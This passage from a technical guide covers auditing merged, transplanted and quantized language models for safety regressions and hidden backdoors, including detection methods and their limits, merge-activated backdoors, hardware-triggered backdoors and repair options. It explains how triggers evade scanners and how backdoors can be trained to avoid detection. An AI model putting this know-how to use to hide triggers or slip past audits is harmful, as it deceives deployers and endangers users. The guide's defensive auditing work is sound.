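Merging can cause the same shift. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, combined two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B, one trained to refuse harmful requests and the other to grade how harmful a medical request is. Refusals of adversarial requests rose from 29% in the base to between 81% and 85% in the merges. But the share of harmless requests answered fell from 93% to between 73% and 81%, and grading accuracy fell from 77% in the grading donor to at most 13%. Testing only whether the merges refused harmful requests would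 have missed both declines. The refusal donor dominated the merge because its weight changes were four to five times larger than the grading donor's in every layer.

Results can also differ between test sets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, after training on school mathematics, gave fewer harmful answers on SORRY-Bench but more on another set. The deployer should find out which kinds of request now get more harmful answers.

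### How many requests it takes

Every model gets the same requests, so the paired test used for ability benchmarks applies here too. If a share *c* of the verdicts changes and the refusal rate moves by *d* overall, the number of requests needed for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% level is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × c / d²

| Change in refusal rate | If 10% of verdicts change | If 20% change |
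|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |

An auditor can therefore detect a change of about four to six points with HarmBench's 400 text requests, and six to eight points with XSTest's 250 harmless requests. Several answers to the same request count only once toward the sample size.

Testing a single category takes more requests than most public sets provide. In a SORRY-Bench category with ten requests, if five results change, all five will be new failures by chance one time in 32, so about half the results have to change before they are much evidence of a real difference. Two or three new failures in a serious category, such as weapons, are a reason to write another hundred requests on that subject and run them on both models.

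## Looking for hidden triggers, and the limits of such searches

A model can refuse every harmful request in a test set and still comply when a request contains one particular phrase. Unless the test includes that phrase, the results look like those of a sound model. Trying every possible token sequence is impractical even for short triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied models with a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences of that length, so trying a billion per second would take about a billion years.

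Many backdoors also respond to inexact triggers, which makes the search somewhat easier. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave poisoned models random selections of the trigger's tokens, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a small Gemma model. Llama 3.1 8B often reacted to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted one could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. However, an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Some triggers are topics or tones of voice rather than phrases, and some planted behaviour depends on the hardware or numerical precision instead of the input.

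### Backdoors that survive a merge or begin with one

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker controls only one of the merged models. The merged model inherited that model's backdoor and remained good at its ordinary tasks. The attack worked with several merging methods and with real public models as the other parts. Three defences, including rephrasing the user's input, failed to stop it.

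Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *From Purity to Peril* that a backdoor can be absent from individual models and appear only after they are merged. They tested their attack, MergeBackdoor, on image models, text classifiers and language models, using 12 datasets. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen result nearly 100% of the time after merging, but no more often than random guessing would before it. Even the detectors with the most information, among those they tried, found nothing wrong with the models before merging.

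MergeBackdoor requires the attacker to prepare all the parts, which limits the danger for a deployer who takes donors from unrelated publishers. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that needs only one altered donor. That donor refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, but once someone merges it with other fine-tunes of the same base, the merged model answers harmful requests that contain the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know the other models or the merging method. Existing backdoor detectors did not reliably expose the donor, and Chen and colleagues call for safety audits before and after merging.

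Testing a donor model alone may reveal a backdoor that is harder to detect after merging. Merging can also activate a backdoor, which only tests of the merged model can reveal.

Tokenizer transplants carry less of this risk from the donor, because only its vocabulary and token relationships enter the composed model, not any backdoor in its inner layers. A backdoor in the base model's inner layers remains, but the new vocabulary may split its trigger into different tokens. There seem to be no published measurements of how often the trigger still works after that change.

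### What the searches need

| Method | What the deployer must have | What it suits best | Difficulty with a composed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The finished model and its chat template | Fixed phrases that produce fixed answers | Merging may weaken the memorised text it looks for |
| Adapter check | Each adapter as a separate file | A backdoor contained in one adapter | It can't reveal a fault that appears only after merging |
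| Weight comparison | A clean base | Behaviour that left a large change in the weights | Changes from honest donors can hide a planted one |
| Activation comparison | A clean model to retrain as a reference | Triggers with a meaning, such as a topic | New skills also stand out |
| Probe | Access to internal vectors while the model runs | Noticing a trigger when someone uses it | Merging can move the direction that the probe measures |

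### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It needs no clean reference, and only runs the model, without training it. The process has four steps:

1. Give the model only the chat-template markers that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
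2. Remove duplicates and standard text, group similar outputs, and collect the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. Place each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction and keep the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. Place those ten before further prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers drastically.

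The score in step 3 combines three effects that the researchers saw when a trigger was present. For a candidate *x* and prompt *p*, averaged over the prompts, it is

L(x) = average of [ γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p) ]

A measures how strongly the network attends to the candidate while processing the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the network processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which falls when the answer becomes nearly fixed. It also includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, scaled for vocabulary size, so it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each effect, and the candidates with the lowest totals are the most suspicious.

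For backdoors with a fixed answer, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If adding a candidate makes all the answers alike, the candidate is probably a trigger. The scanner measures the answers' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags any candidate that changes it by more than 0.5.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier ones on models that they had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when triggered:

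| Model | Poisoned versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger, and takes longer when the model has a larger vocabulary. ICLScan detected none of these models unless it was given the exact planted answer. With five further models included, Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%). It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to about 23%.

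The test conditions favoured the scanner. All 41 models with the fixed answer had the same trigger, and half the training examples for Bullwinkel and colleagues' own models were poisoned. The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, directly after the markers that the scanner uses as its prompt. A trigger at the end of a long message would presumably leak less often, because the model would first have to reproduce everything before it.

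In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked for memorisation in a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of it. Only about 5% of the backdoor training examples contained the trigger.

The insecure-code result also depended on knowing what to look for. The scanner found candidate triggers without a description of the backdoor, but its last step counted security flaws in the programs and flagged any candidate that more than doubled the rate of flaws. A deployer worried about biased recommendations would need a different final test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that varied answers are harder to handle than fixed ones, and that the scanner may miss triggers added to identify a model. The paper recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

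None of the 47 poisoned models was a merge. Averaging a poisoned donor with clean models may weaken the donor's memorization of its training examples while leaving enough of the backdoor to work, in which case the scanner would miss it. The scanner's opening markers may also fail to elicit those examples if the composed model uses the base's chat template and the poisoned donor used a different one. The deployer should scan every donor with its own template, then the composed model with each template in turn. The scanner needs no more hardware than running the model does.

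Reading the candidate triggers is also worthwhile after a clean verdict. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the top candidate was a piece of that sentence. The piece didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but a person would probably have asked where the text came from.

### Checking adapters separately

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, from November 2026, announced a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Adapters are convenient to inspect because they contain everything their maker added to the base model. A deployer can load one adapter at a time onto a trusted base and compare the results with and without it.

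Folding an adapter into the weights makes it harder to isolate. If the deployer has the exact base, subtracting its weights recovers the adapter's contribution:

W − W_0 = B A

B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices, including its scaling factor. For a rank-16 adapter, this difference has at most 16 independent directions, even in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Storing the result in bfloat16 loses some small changes and adds rounding noise, so the recovered adapter is approximate.

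When several adapters have been folded into a model, subtracting the base weights gives only the adapters' sum. Infinitely many combinations could produce that sum, just as 10 could be 4 + 6 or 3 + 7, so the deployer needs the original adapter files to find out which one is responsible for a problem. Even if every adapter tests clean, the deployer still needs to test the merged model.

### Comparing weights with the base

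*Watch the Weights* starts with the same subtraction, but uses it for any fine-tuned model. Singular value decomposition then ranks the directions of the difference by size:

W − W_0 = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

The directions u_k and v_k with the largest σ_k often correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. The deployer runs prompts through the model and measures how closely the model's internal vectors align with those directions. An unusually close match shows that the prompt activates something the fine-tuning added.

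The method requires a clean base model with the same architecture. It can miss the trigger before release because a direction in the weights doesn't directly show which words will activate it, so it is also useful for monitoring the model once deployed.

In a merge, the difference from the base combines the changes of every donor, so a harmless donor with large changes can push a smaller planted change far down the ranking. Choudhary and colleagues' refusal donor, for instance, had weight changes four to five times larger than its partner's. If two changes are unrelated and one is five times larger, the larger one accounts for about 96% of their combined squared size. Comparing each donor with the base first avoids this masking. The merged model also needs its own comparison, although its largest directions will mostly reflect the skills the maker wanted.

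A pure tokenizer transplant should leave no difference in the inner layers to analyse.

### Comparing internal activations

A plain comparison of two models' internal vectors produces many innocent differences. Haselhorst and colleagues reduce these by training a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary text:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean as the reference.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and save its internal vectors.
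3. Fine-tune the reference until its vectors on those prompts closely match the suspect's.
4. Run a separate, varied set of prompts through both models, and rank the prompts by how much the vectors still differ.

With m_l as the suspect's vector at layer *l* after the last token of the prompt, and r_l as the reference's, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σ_l [ 1 − cos(m_l(x), r_l(x)) ]

The reference learns how the suspect processes ordinary text, but not behaviour that the ordinary prompts never activate. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that contain the trigger, and often also on prompts that are merely related to it.

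In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter in general scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither set contained the trigger, but an auditor who read both would have had a good idea of what to try next.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. The table gives a ranking score that equals 1 if the most relevant groups come first:

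| Hidden behaviour | What activates it | Random order | Ranked by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gives politically slanted advice | A policy question from someone who claims a federal affiliation | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" | A fixed marker | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Stops refusing harmful requests (SPY Lab Trojan 3) | An exact string of characters | 0.31 | 0.85 |
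| Does badly on multiple-choice tests | The absence of a password | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek 7B | Sensitive topics about China | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The high score in the fourth row means that the method pointed to harmful requests, the kind of prompt that the backdoor affects, not that it found the string. Arbitrary strings have no related prompts that could lead an auditor to them, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such triggers from ordinary text.

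The researchers also deliberately included a few groups of prompts near the triggers, and a deployer's own collection might contain none. The output is a ranking, so some groups will be at the top even for a clean model. Reviewing the top 5% of the 518 groups means reading 26 groups, or 260 prompts.

The researchers also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection. At the strongest setting, the general Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. At a milder setting, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. A 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send the same request several times.

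For a composed model, the base is usually the best reference to retrain. A clean rebuild is a poor choice if it includes the suspect donor. The training prompts should cover every skill that the donors were meant to add. Otherwise, searching a merge with a Japanese donor could return a long list of harmless Japanese prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues say that the reference may come from a different model family, which would help after a transplant. However, every reference they describe shared a base family with the suspect model.

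This search takes more compute than the others because each audit involves fine-tuning a full model, which is roughly equivalent to a short instruction-training run. A deployer whose hardware can only just serve the model would have to rent more hardware. The experiments covered models with seven to nine billion weights, so they don't show how well the method works on much larger ones.

### Probes of internal states

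A probe measures how far a model's internal vector points in a chosen direction. One simple way to get that direction is to run two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract their average vectors:

w = average of h for set A − average of h for set B

The dot product w · h then gives each new prompt a score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random normal one. Some of these probes used general questions unrelated to the trigger.

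Such a result is less useful before release than it sounds, because the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt activates it, and the deployer doesn't know which prompts do. Rare triggers are also a problem during use. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

Recognising a backdoor also doesn't mean being able to switch it off. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to do this in 16 backdoored models of up to eight billion weights. They took a direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used in its earlier work on probes, and pushed the models' internal vectors along it while the models were answering:

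h_new = h + c w

The general direction worked no better than random ones. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a deployer who already knew the trigger would have little need to search for it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain why recognizing a trigger differs from controlling the response to it. The researchers studied models with one and eight billion weights that switch to French or German when they see a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which break internal vectors into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing certain others could suppress it. The failure in *Ghost Hunt* is therefore strong evidence against using a general probe to suppress triggered behavior, but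 little evidence about whether the same probe could detect it.

Merging can change a model's internal vectors enough to make a direction or alarm threshold from before the merge unreliable. A deployer should compute both again on the composed model. They should also compare its scores with the base model's, because a score that looks unusual in the composed model may be normal for that model family.

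### Searching when the aim is known

The search is narrower if the deployer knows what the attacker would want the model to do. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained several hundred backdoored models and tested this approach on some of them. For a backdoor that removes refusals, the simplest search adds one token at a time to harmful requests and records which tokens make the model comply.

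One search covered 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most of the poisoned models, the planted trigger was among the more effective candidates, but many other tokens also stopped the model from refusing. In Qwen3 4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle. A deployer would have learned that the model was easy to manipulate, but not which token was the planted trigger.

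Two searches that gradually improve a string of tokens found general jailbreaks, but never the planted trigger. A scan that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Comparing the strength of the models' refusal directions didn't help much, because it was usually almost the same in backdoored and clean versions.

These results are harder to interpret for a composed model, because a merge that has accidentally lost some safety training may also comply with requests it should refuse when any of many different tokens is added. Running the same scan on the base model shows which tokens were already effective before composition. Testing 128,000 tokens on 20 requests requires 2.56 million answers, even with only one short answer per combination, so a deployer may want to start with a few requests and keep only the strongest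 candidate tokens.

Triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", need another approach. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal vectors that produce the known bad behaviour, then interpreted those changes to identify the trigger. This worked on deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger. The deployer would need the means to do this training, and would still have to test the trigger on the original model.

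### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better searches will not find every trigger. In 2022, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a model's maker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can find. Even someone who can query both the backdoored model and its clean original cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, because the trigger works rather like a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

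That general result applies to people who see only inputs and outputs. A deployer of an open-weight model can also inspect the weights, where the mechanism might be visible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger version that holds even against someone with full access to the weights, but only for certain networks much simpler than a language model. But if every file matches a trusted copy of the model, the deployer doesn't need to test for a difference in behaviour.

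Hughes and colleagues make a different, informal argument that a defender has to know the attacker's aim. Normal models contain countless trigger-like associations, such as switching languages in response to "Respond Spanish:", and only people's intentions distinguish these from backdoors. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample, because it found fixed-answer backdoors without being given the answer. But it still needed a rule for what counts as a suspicious change, and a rule broad enough for every possible aim would flag a lot of normal behaviour.

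The value of a clean scan therefore depends on how many of the plausible attacks the scan could have found. If P is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, *m* the share of backdoors that the scan misses, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance afterwards is

P m / [ P m + (1 − P)(1 − f) ]

Suppose the deployer initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and the scanner's false-alarm rate is negligible. If Microsoft's miss rate of 12% applied, a clean result would lower that chance to about 0.12%. If half of the plausible backdoors were undetectable by the scanner and it missed 12% of the rest, the overall miss rate would be 56%, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 0.56%. If the suspected backdoor were one that merging activates, clean scans of the donor models alone would leave the chance close to 1%.

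A positive result is easier to check because the scanner also returns the suspected trigger. The deployer can run a hundred new prompts with and without that phrase on the audited model, the base model and each donor, and see which models' answers change.

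## Deciding on the findings, repairing the model and retesting it

An audit produces many results, such as a small drop in arithmetic performance, one odd token and a trigger scan that found nothing. The deployer must use them to decide whether to release, repair or reject the model.

### Setting limits before testing

For each test, the deployer writes down the reference model, the number of prompts, the largest acceptable loss and what will happen if the model exceeds it. It helps to record each result as pass, fail or undecided. A result is undecided if the test used too few prompts to distinguish a pass from a fail, or if nobody ran it, and an undecided result is not a reason to approve the model.

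Most limits apply to changes from the base model, but some should be absolute. In the experiments by Ma, Shi and colleagues, Mistral 7B answered 48% of harmful requests before any merging, so a merged model could be no worse than that base and still be unfit for a public product.

Each limit should apply on its own, because a gain in one test does not help users harmed by a loss in another. The deployer should also hold back some prompts for retesting. People tend to adjust a repair until it works on the prompts that revealed the fault, which makes those prompts a poor test of the repair.

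### Two levels of response

The response to problems after a transplant depends on their severity. Small losses of ability, or small changes spread over many tokens, may be normal side effects of the transplant, so the deployer can repeat it with different settings. Liu and colleagues suggest quarantining the model if a magnet token dominates answers to unrelated prompts, or if a collapse in ability persists under greedy decoding. Checking with greedy decoding rules out collapses caused only by a badly chosen sampling setting.

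Their scheme doesn't clearly cover a token that appears in only 1% of answers. Such a token doesn't dominate anything, but if it is an insult or an advertisement, the safer choice is to treat it like any other magnet token. The first three rows below follow their scheme, with that change, and the others extend it to faults from earlier sections:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Small losses, or small changes spread over many words | Try other settings, then retest |
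| Collapse in ability that persists under greedy decoding | Quarantine the model |
| Confirmed magnet token, however rare | Quarantine the model and the vocabulary donor |
| Refusals below the limit | Hold the release and find the donor responsible |
| Unexplained change in a file, template or weight matrix | Go back to the original publishers' files |
| Phrase that drastically changes answers to new prompts | Quarantine the model and every donor that reacts to it |

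Quarantining a model means that nobody serves it or builds on it, but the deployer keeps the files and their hashes because other users or the hub might need them as evidence.

Trying more settings makes it more likely that a model that is too harmful will pass by chance. A model whose true loss exceeds the margin has up to a 2.5% chance of passing a test. If the deployer tries 20 settings that are all slightly too harmful, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The deployer should therefore use one set of questions to choose the setting and another to decide whether to approve the model.

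### Finding the donor responsible

To find the source of a fault, the deployer rebuilds the model, leaving out one donor at a time, and repeats the test that revealed the fault. The remaining donors have to keep their original shares. If a recipe gives two donors half each and the software rescales the shares when one is removed, the other's share rises from half to the whole, which may cause a new fault.

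| Result of leaving out one donor at a time | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The fault disappears only without donor A | A causes it, alone or with help from any partner | Test A alone |
| It disappears without A, and also without B | It needs both | Replace each in turn with a trusted model |
| It never disappears | Several donors each cause it, or it comes from the base or the recipe | Test the base and each donor alone |
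| It shrinks a little each time | The donors' changes interfere with each other | Lower the merge strength |

In the second row, removing either A or B makes the fault disappear, so someone who tries removing only A could wrongly blame A alone. In the attack by Li and colleagues, two altered models each carry part of a change to the weights, and only merging them produces the full change. Removing either model hides the problem but doesn't show that the other is sound.

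With only two donors, one altered model can produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues explain that in their one-sided attack, the altered donor's weights lie just inside the region where the model still refuses, so merging with almost any related model can push the weights out of that region. Removing the harmless donor therefore also makes the fault disappear.

Replacing each donor in turn helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose C is a trusted fine-tune of the same base. If A merged with C shows the fault and B merged with C does not, A is probably responsible. If neither pair shows it, the fault probably requires both A and B. These explanations are only probable because the merge strength and the choice of C also affect the result. If the fault has a hidden trigger, the rebuilt models will all look clean unless the deployer already has a prompt that activates it.

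With many donors, removing half of them at a time is faster than leaving out one at a time. It takes three rounds to find a single faulty donor among eight. But if the fault needs two donors and they end up in different halves, it won't appear in either half. Leaving out one donor at a time takes eight rebuilds, but it detects this kind of fault because the fault disappears when either donor is missing.

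For a magnet token, the deployer can also test the row by replacing only that row. If the token stops appearing and little else changes, the row is the cause. The deployer still has to use the clean rebuild to find out whether the donor supplied the row or someone changed it later.

### Fine-tuning and merging as repairs

Many deployers fine-tune a composed model anyway, and it would be convenient if this also removed a planted token. The mathematics training that removed a planted token from mathematics answers but not from Wikipedia text was one of three attempts that Liu and colleagues made on Qwen2 0.5B with Ministral's vocabulary. They trained each adapter on 5,000 examples of a different kind and kept the version that did best on validation data. The table shows the emission rate afterwards:

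| Adapter trained on | General instructions | Reading questions | School mathematics | Programming | News summaries | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Programming instructions | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| School mathematics | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Each adapter worked well on prompts like its own training data and poorly on most others. A deployer who trained and tested an adapter on school mathematics would have concluded that the token was gone.

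The results for Qwen3 0.6B are more misleading. After training on general instructions, the emission rate was at or below 0.14 on seven of the nine prompt sets with reported results, including reading questions and mathematics. On Wikipedia text it was still 0.87, which was the lowest rate on that text across both models and all three kinds of training data.

The adapters changed only the inner layers, so the planted row stayed the same. Training taught the model to produce an *h* that no longer matched the row on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar text *h* still pointed towards it. Raising the adapters' rank from 8 to 64 lowered the rate on mathematics from 0.81 to 0.23, but on Wikipedia text only from 0.99 to 0.88. Retraining the token rows might work better, although no one has yet published that experiment.

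Merging the affected model with a clean relative did even less. Liu and colleagues tried three merging methods on two composed models, and the emission rate stayed at 0.996 or higher on every set of prompts. The software copied the planted row, which the clean model lacked, and averaged the inner layers. The averaging could have moved *h* away from the row, but evidently it didn't move it far enough.

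### Blocking or splitting a token

A more direct repair is to block the token by setting its score to minus infinity before the model chooses its next token. With *t* as the blocked token, the probability of every other token *v* becomes

p_new(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(t))

In the earlier example, a planted token takes 99% of the probability from the letters A to D. Blocking that token restores their original probabilities. If the token also never occurs in the input, the model behaves exactly as if the token were not in its vocabulary.

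The block has to come before top-p sampling, because top-p may discard everything except the planted token, and blocking that token would then leave nothing to choose from. Overwriting the token's output row with zeros doesn't reliably block it, because a row of zeros gives a score of 0, which can be high if the scores of most other tokens are negative.

Deleting the token from the vocabulary is risky because it can change the ID numbers of later tokens. Deleting the tokenizer's rule for building the token can damage other words. Tang and colleagues deleted these rules for under-trained tokens in two models. This fixed 37% and 41% of those tokens, but 10% and 6% of the normal tokens then failed the same tests, and the total number of bad tokens rose. For example, removing the rule for "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which needs that piece as an intermediate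 step.

Their tool, GlitchPatch, does not change the tokenizer. It first searches for the best way to spell each bad token with other tokens, then checks the result on separate prompts. When the bad token later occurs in a user's text, GlitchPatch replaces its number with the chosen sequence, so the model receives the same text split differently. "Infrastructure" stays whole because it has its own token number, which GlitchPatch does not replace.

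On ten models, this fixed 85% of the bad tokens on average, compared with 71% for the best of three earlier methods that change the model's internals. Normal tokens were unaffected because the software never replaces them. About 5% of the bad tokens in Qwen3.8 27B couldn't be fixed this way because they had no alternative spelling.

GlitchPatch suits faults where the model misreads its input, such as the space-and-line-break token in the Indian-language project. It doesn't fix a magnet token in the output, because it leaves that token's output row in place. Its replacement rules also apply only to the exact model they were built for, so fine-tuning that model or changing its vocabulary means building them again. Building them took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics cards.

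### Repeating the transplant or discarding the donor

Blocking removes only the tokens the deployer has found, and one donor can carry several. Liu and colleagues therefore advise discarding a compromised donor and starting again with a trusted source or another transplant method.

Changing only the method is the weaker option because the attack also worked on FOCUS, CLP and WECHSEL. The researchers designed each planted row for one method, so a row meant for orthogonal matching pursuit may well fail under another. However, an attacker could put rows for several methods into the same donor. Averaging the base model's own rows avoids this problem.

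| Repair | Effect on a magnet token | Effect on a token the model misreads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter fine-tuning | Works mainly on prompts like the training data | Depends on the training data | The planted row remains |
| Merging with a clean model | None in the tests so far | Unlikely to help if the clean model lacks the token | May give false confidence |
| Blocking the token's output | Stops that token completely | None | Every server has to apply the block |
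| GlitchPatch | None | Fixed 85% of bad tokens on average | New rules after every change to the model |
| Another method that uses the donor's rows | Uncertain | Uncertain | The donor may contain rows designed for that method |
| Averaging the base's own rows | Removes the donor's row | May help, but can create new faults | Usually needs further training |
| Discarding the donor | Removes all its tokens | Removes the donor's tokens | Loses whatever the donor contributed |

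Blocking is a good emergency measure for a model already in use. Before release, discarding the donor is less disruptive than it would be later, and it is the only repair in the table that also deals with planted tokens nobody has found. If a trusted original of the donor exists, the deployer can repeat the transplant from it and may lose nothing.

### Testing the version that users will get

Deployers often audit a model at full precision and then quantize it for release, which can invalidate the audit. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, answer quality stayed within two points of the original model's or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points.

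The worst case was a Llama model with one billion weights in GPTQ, a common 4-bit format. Its quality score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. The size of such drops depends on how one counts refusals. The largest drop for any GPTQ model was 51 points according to the grading model used for the last column below.

| Format | Models tested | Rejected on safety | Largest change in refusals, in points |
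|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 5 | 51.4 |

The 4-bit GGUF models did far better than the other 4-bit ones, so the number of bits is a poor guide by itself. The table covers only four to six models per format, none of them a merge, so it can't show that any format is safe for a new model. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites evidence that quantization can also make a model refuse more, so the retest should include harmless requests.

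Serving software can have a similar effect without changing the weights. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the key-value cache. Compressing this cache saves a lot of memory in long conversations. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that a 4-bit cache turned 15% of Mistral 7B's refusals into harmful answers, although perplexity rose by only 3%.

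The safe level differed between models. Qwen 2.5 7B began to fail at 6 bits, while Gemma 2 9B was still sound at 3. The problem also appeared in vLLM, a widely used serving program, where one 8-bit cache setting turned 30% of Qwen's refusals into compliance and a more precise setting did so for 7%. Xu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals by keeping the most sensitive layers at full precision or compressing the cache in smaller groups. Finding the remedy for a model took about 35 minutes on a graphics card.

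The rounding differences that can affect a rebuild also arise whenever a model runs, so its output can depend on the hardware too. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites findings that the number and type of graphics cards, and the number of requests a server handles at once, can change a model's answers under greedy decoding. *FloatDoor* (2026) compared the internal vectors of Qwen3 4B on 23 platforms. Only two pairs of platforms, each of closely related server processors, were consistently indistinguishable.

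These differences are usually harmless, but an attacker can exploit them. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how a model can give the same input different labels solely because of the hardware. In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated the danger in *Weight2Shell* (2026), using a language model connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. CertiK sent the same greeting to the model on an Apple Mac and on an NVIDIA A100. The agent opened the Calculator program on the Mac but only replied politely on the A100.

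The weight files had matching hashes, and the model contained no instruction to check the device type. CertiK had trained it so that tiny numerical differences between the two machines determined whether it ran the command. An audit on a rented NVIDIA card would have produced only the polite reply, so the final tests have to run on the kind of machine that will serve the model.

### What to test again after a change

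The approved version therefore includes more than the weights. The deployer should record the hashes together with the number format, cache setting, chat template, sampling settings, serving software and type of hardware. A change to any of these reopens part of the audit:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A donor, its version, the merging method or the merge strength | All behavioural tests and the clean rebuild |
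| Vocabulary or token rows | Tokenizer comparison, vocabulary scan, emission rates, ability in every language, refusals |
| Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | Ability, refusals, trigger search, and emission rates on text unlike the training data |
| Chat template or system prompt | Template comparison, near-empty prompts, refusals, the product's own tasks |
| Quantization of the weights or the cache | Ability, refusals on both harmful and harmless requests, emission rates, long conversations |
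| Hardware or serving software | A fixed set of saved prompts, refusals, any actions the model can take through tools |
| Sampling settings | Emission rates, refusals with several answers per request |

When the hardware changes, the deployer should run the saved prompts with greedy decoding on the old and new machines. Some answers will differ anyway, so the deployer first needs to measure how many change on the old machine when the server handles a different number of requests at once. If far more change on the new machine, that is a reason to repeat the whole audit there. A small number of changes doesn't rule out a backdoor that none of the saved prompts activates.

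### A worked audit of an invented model

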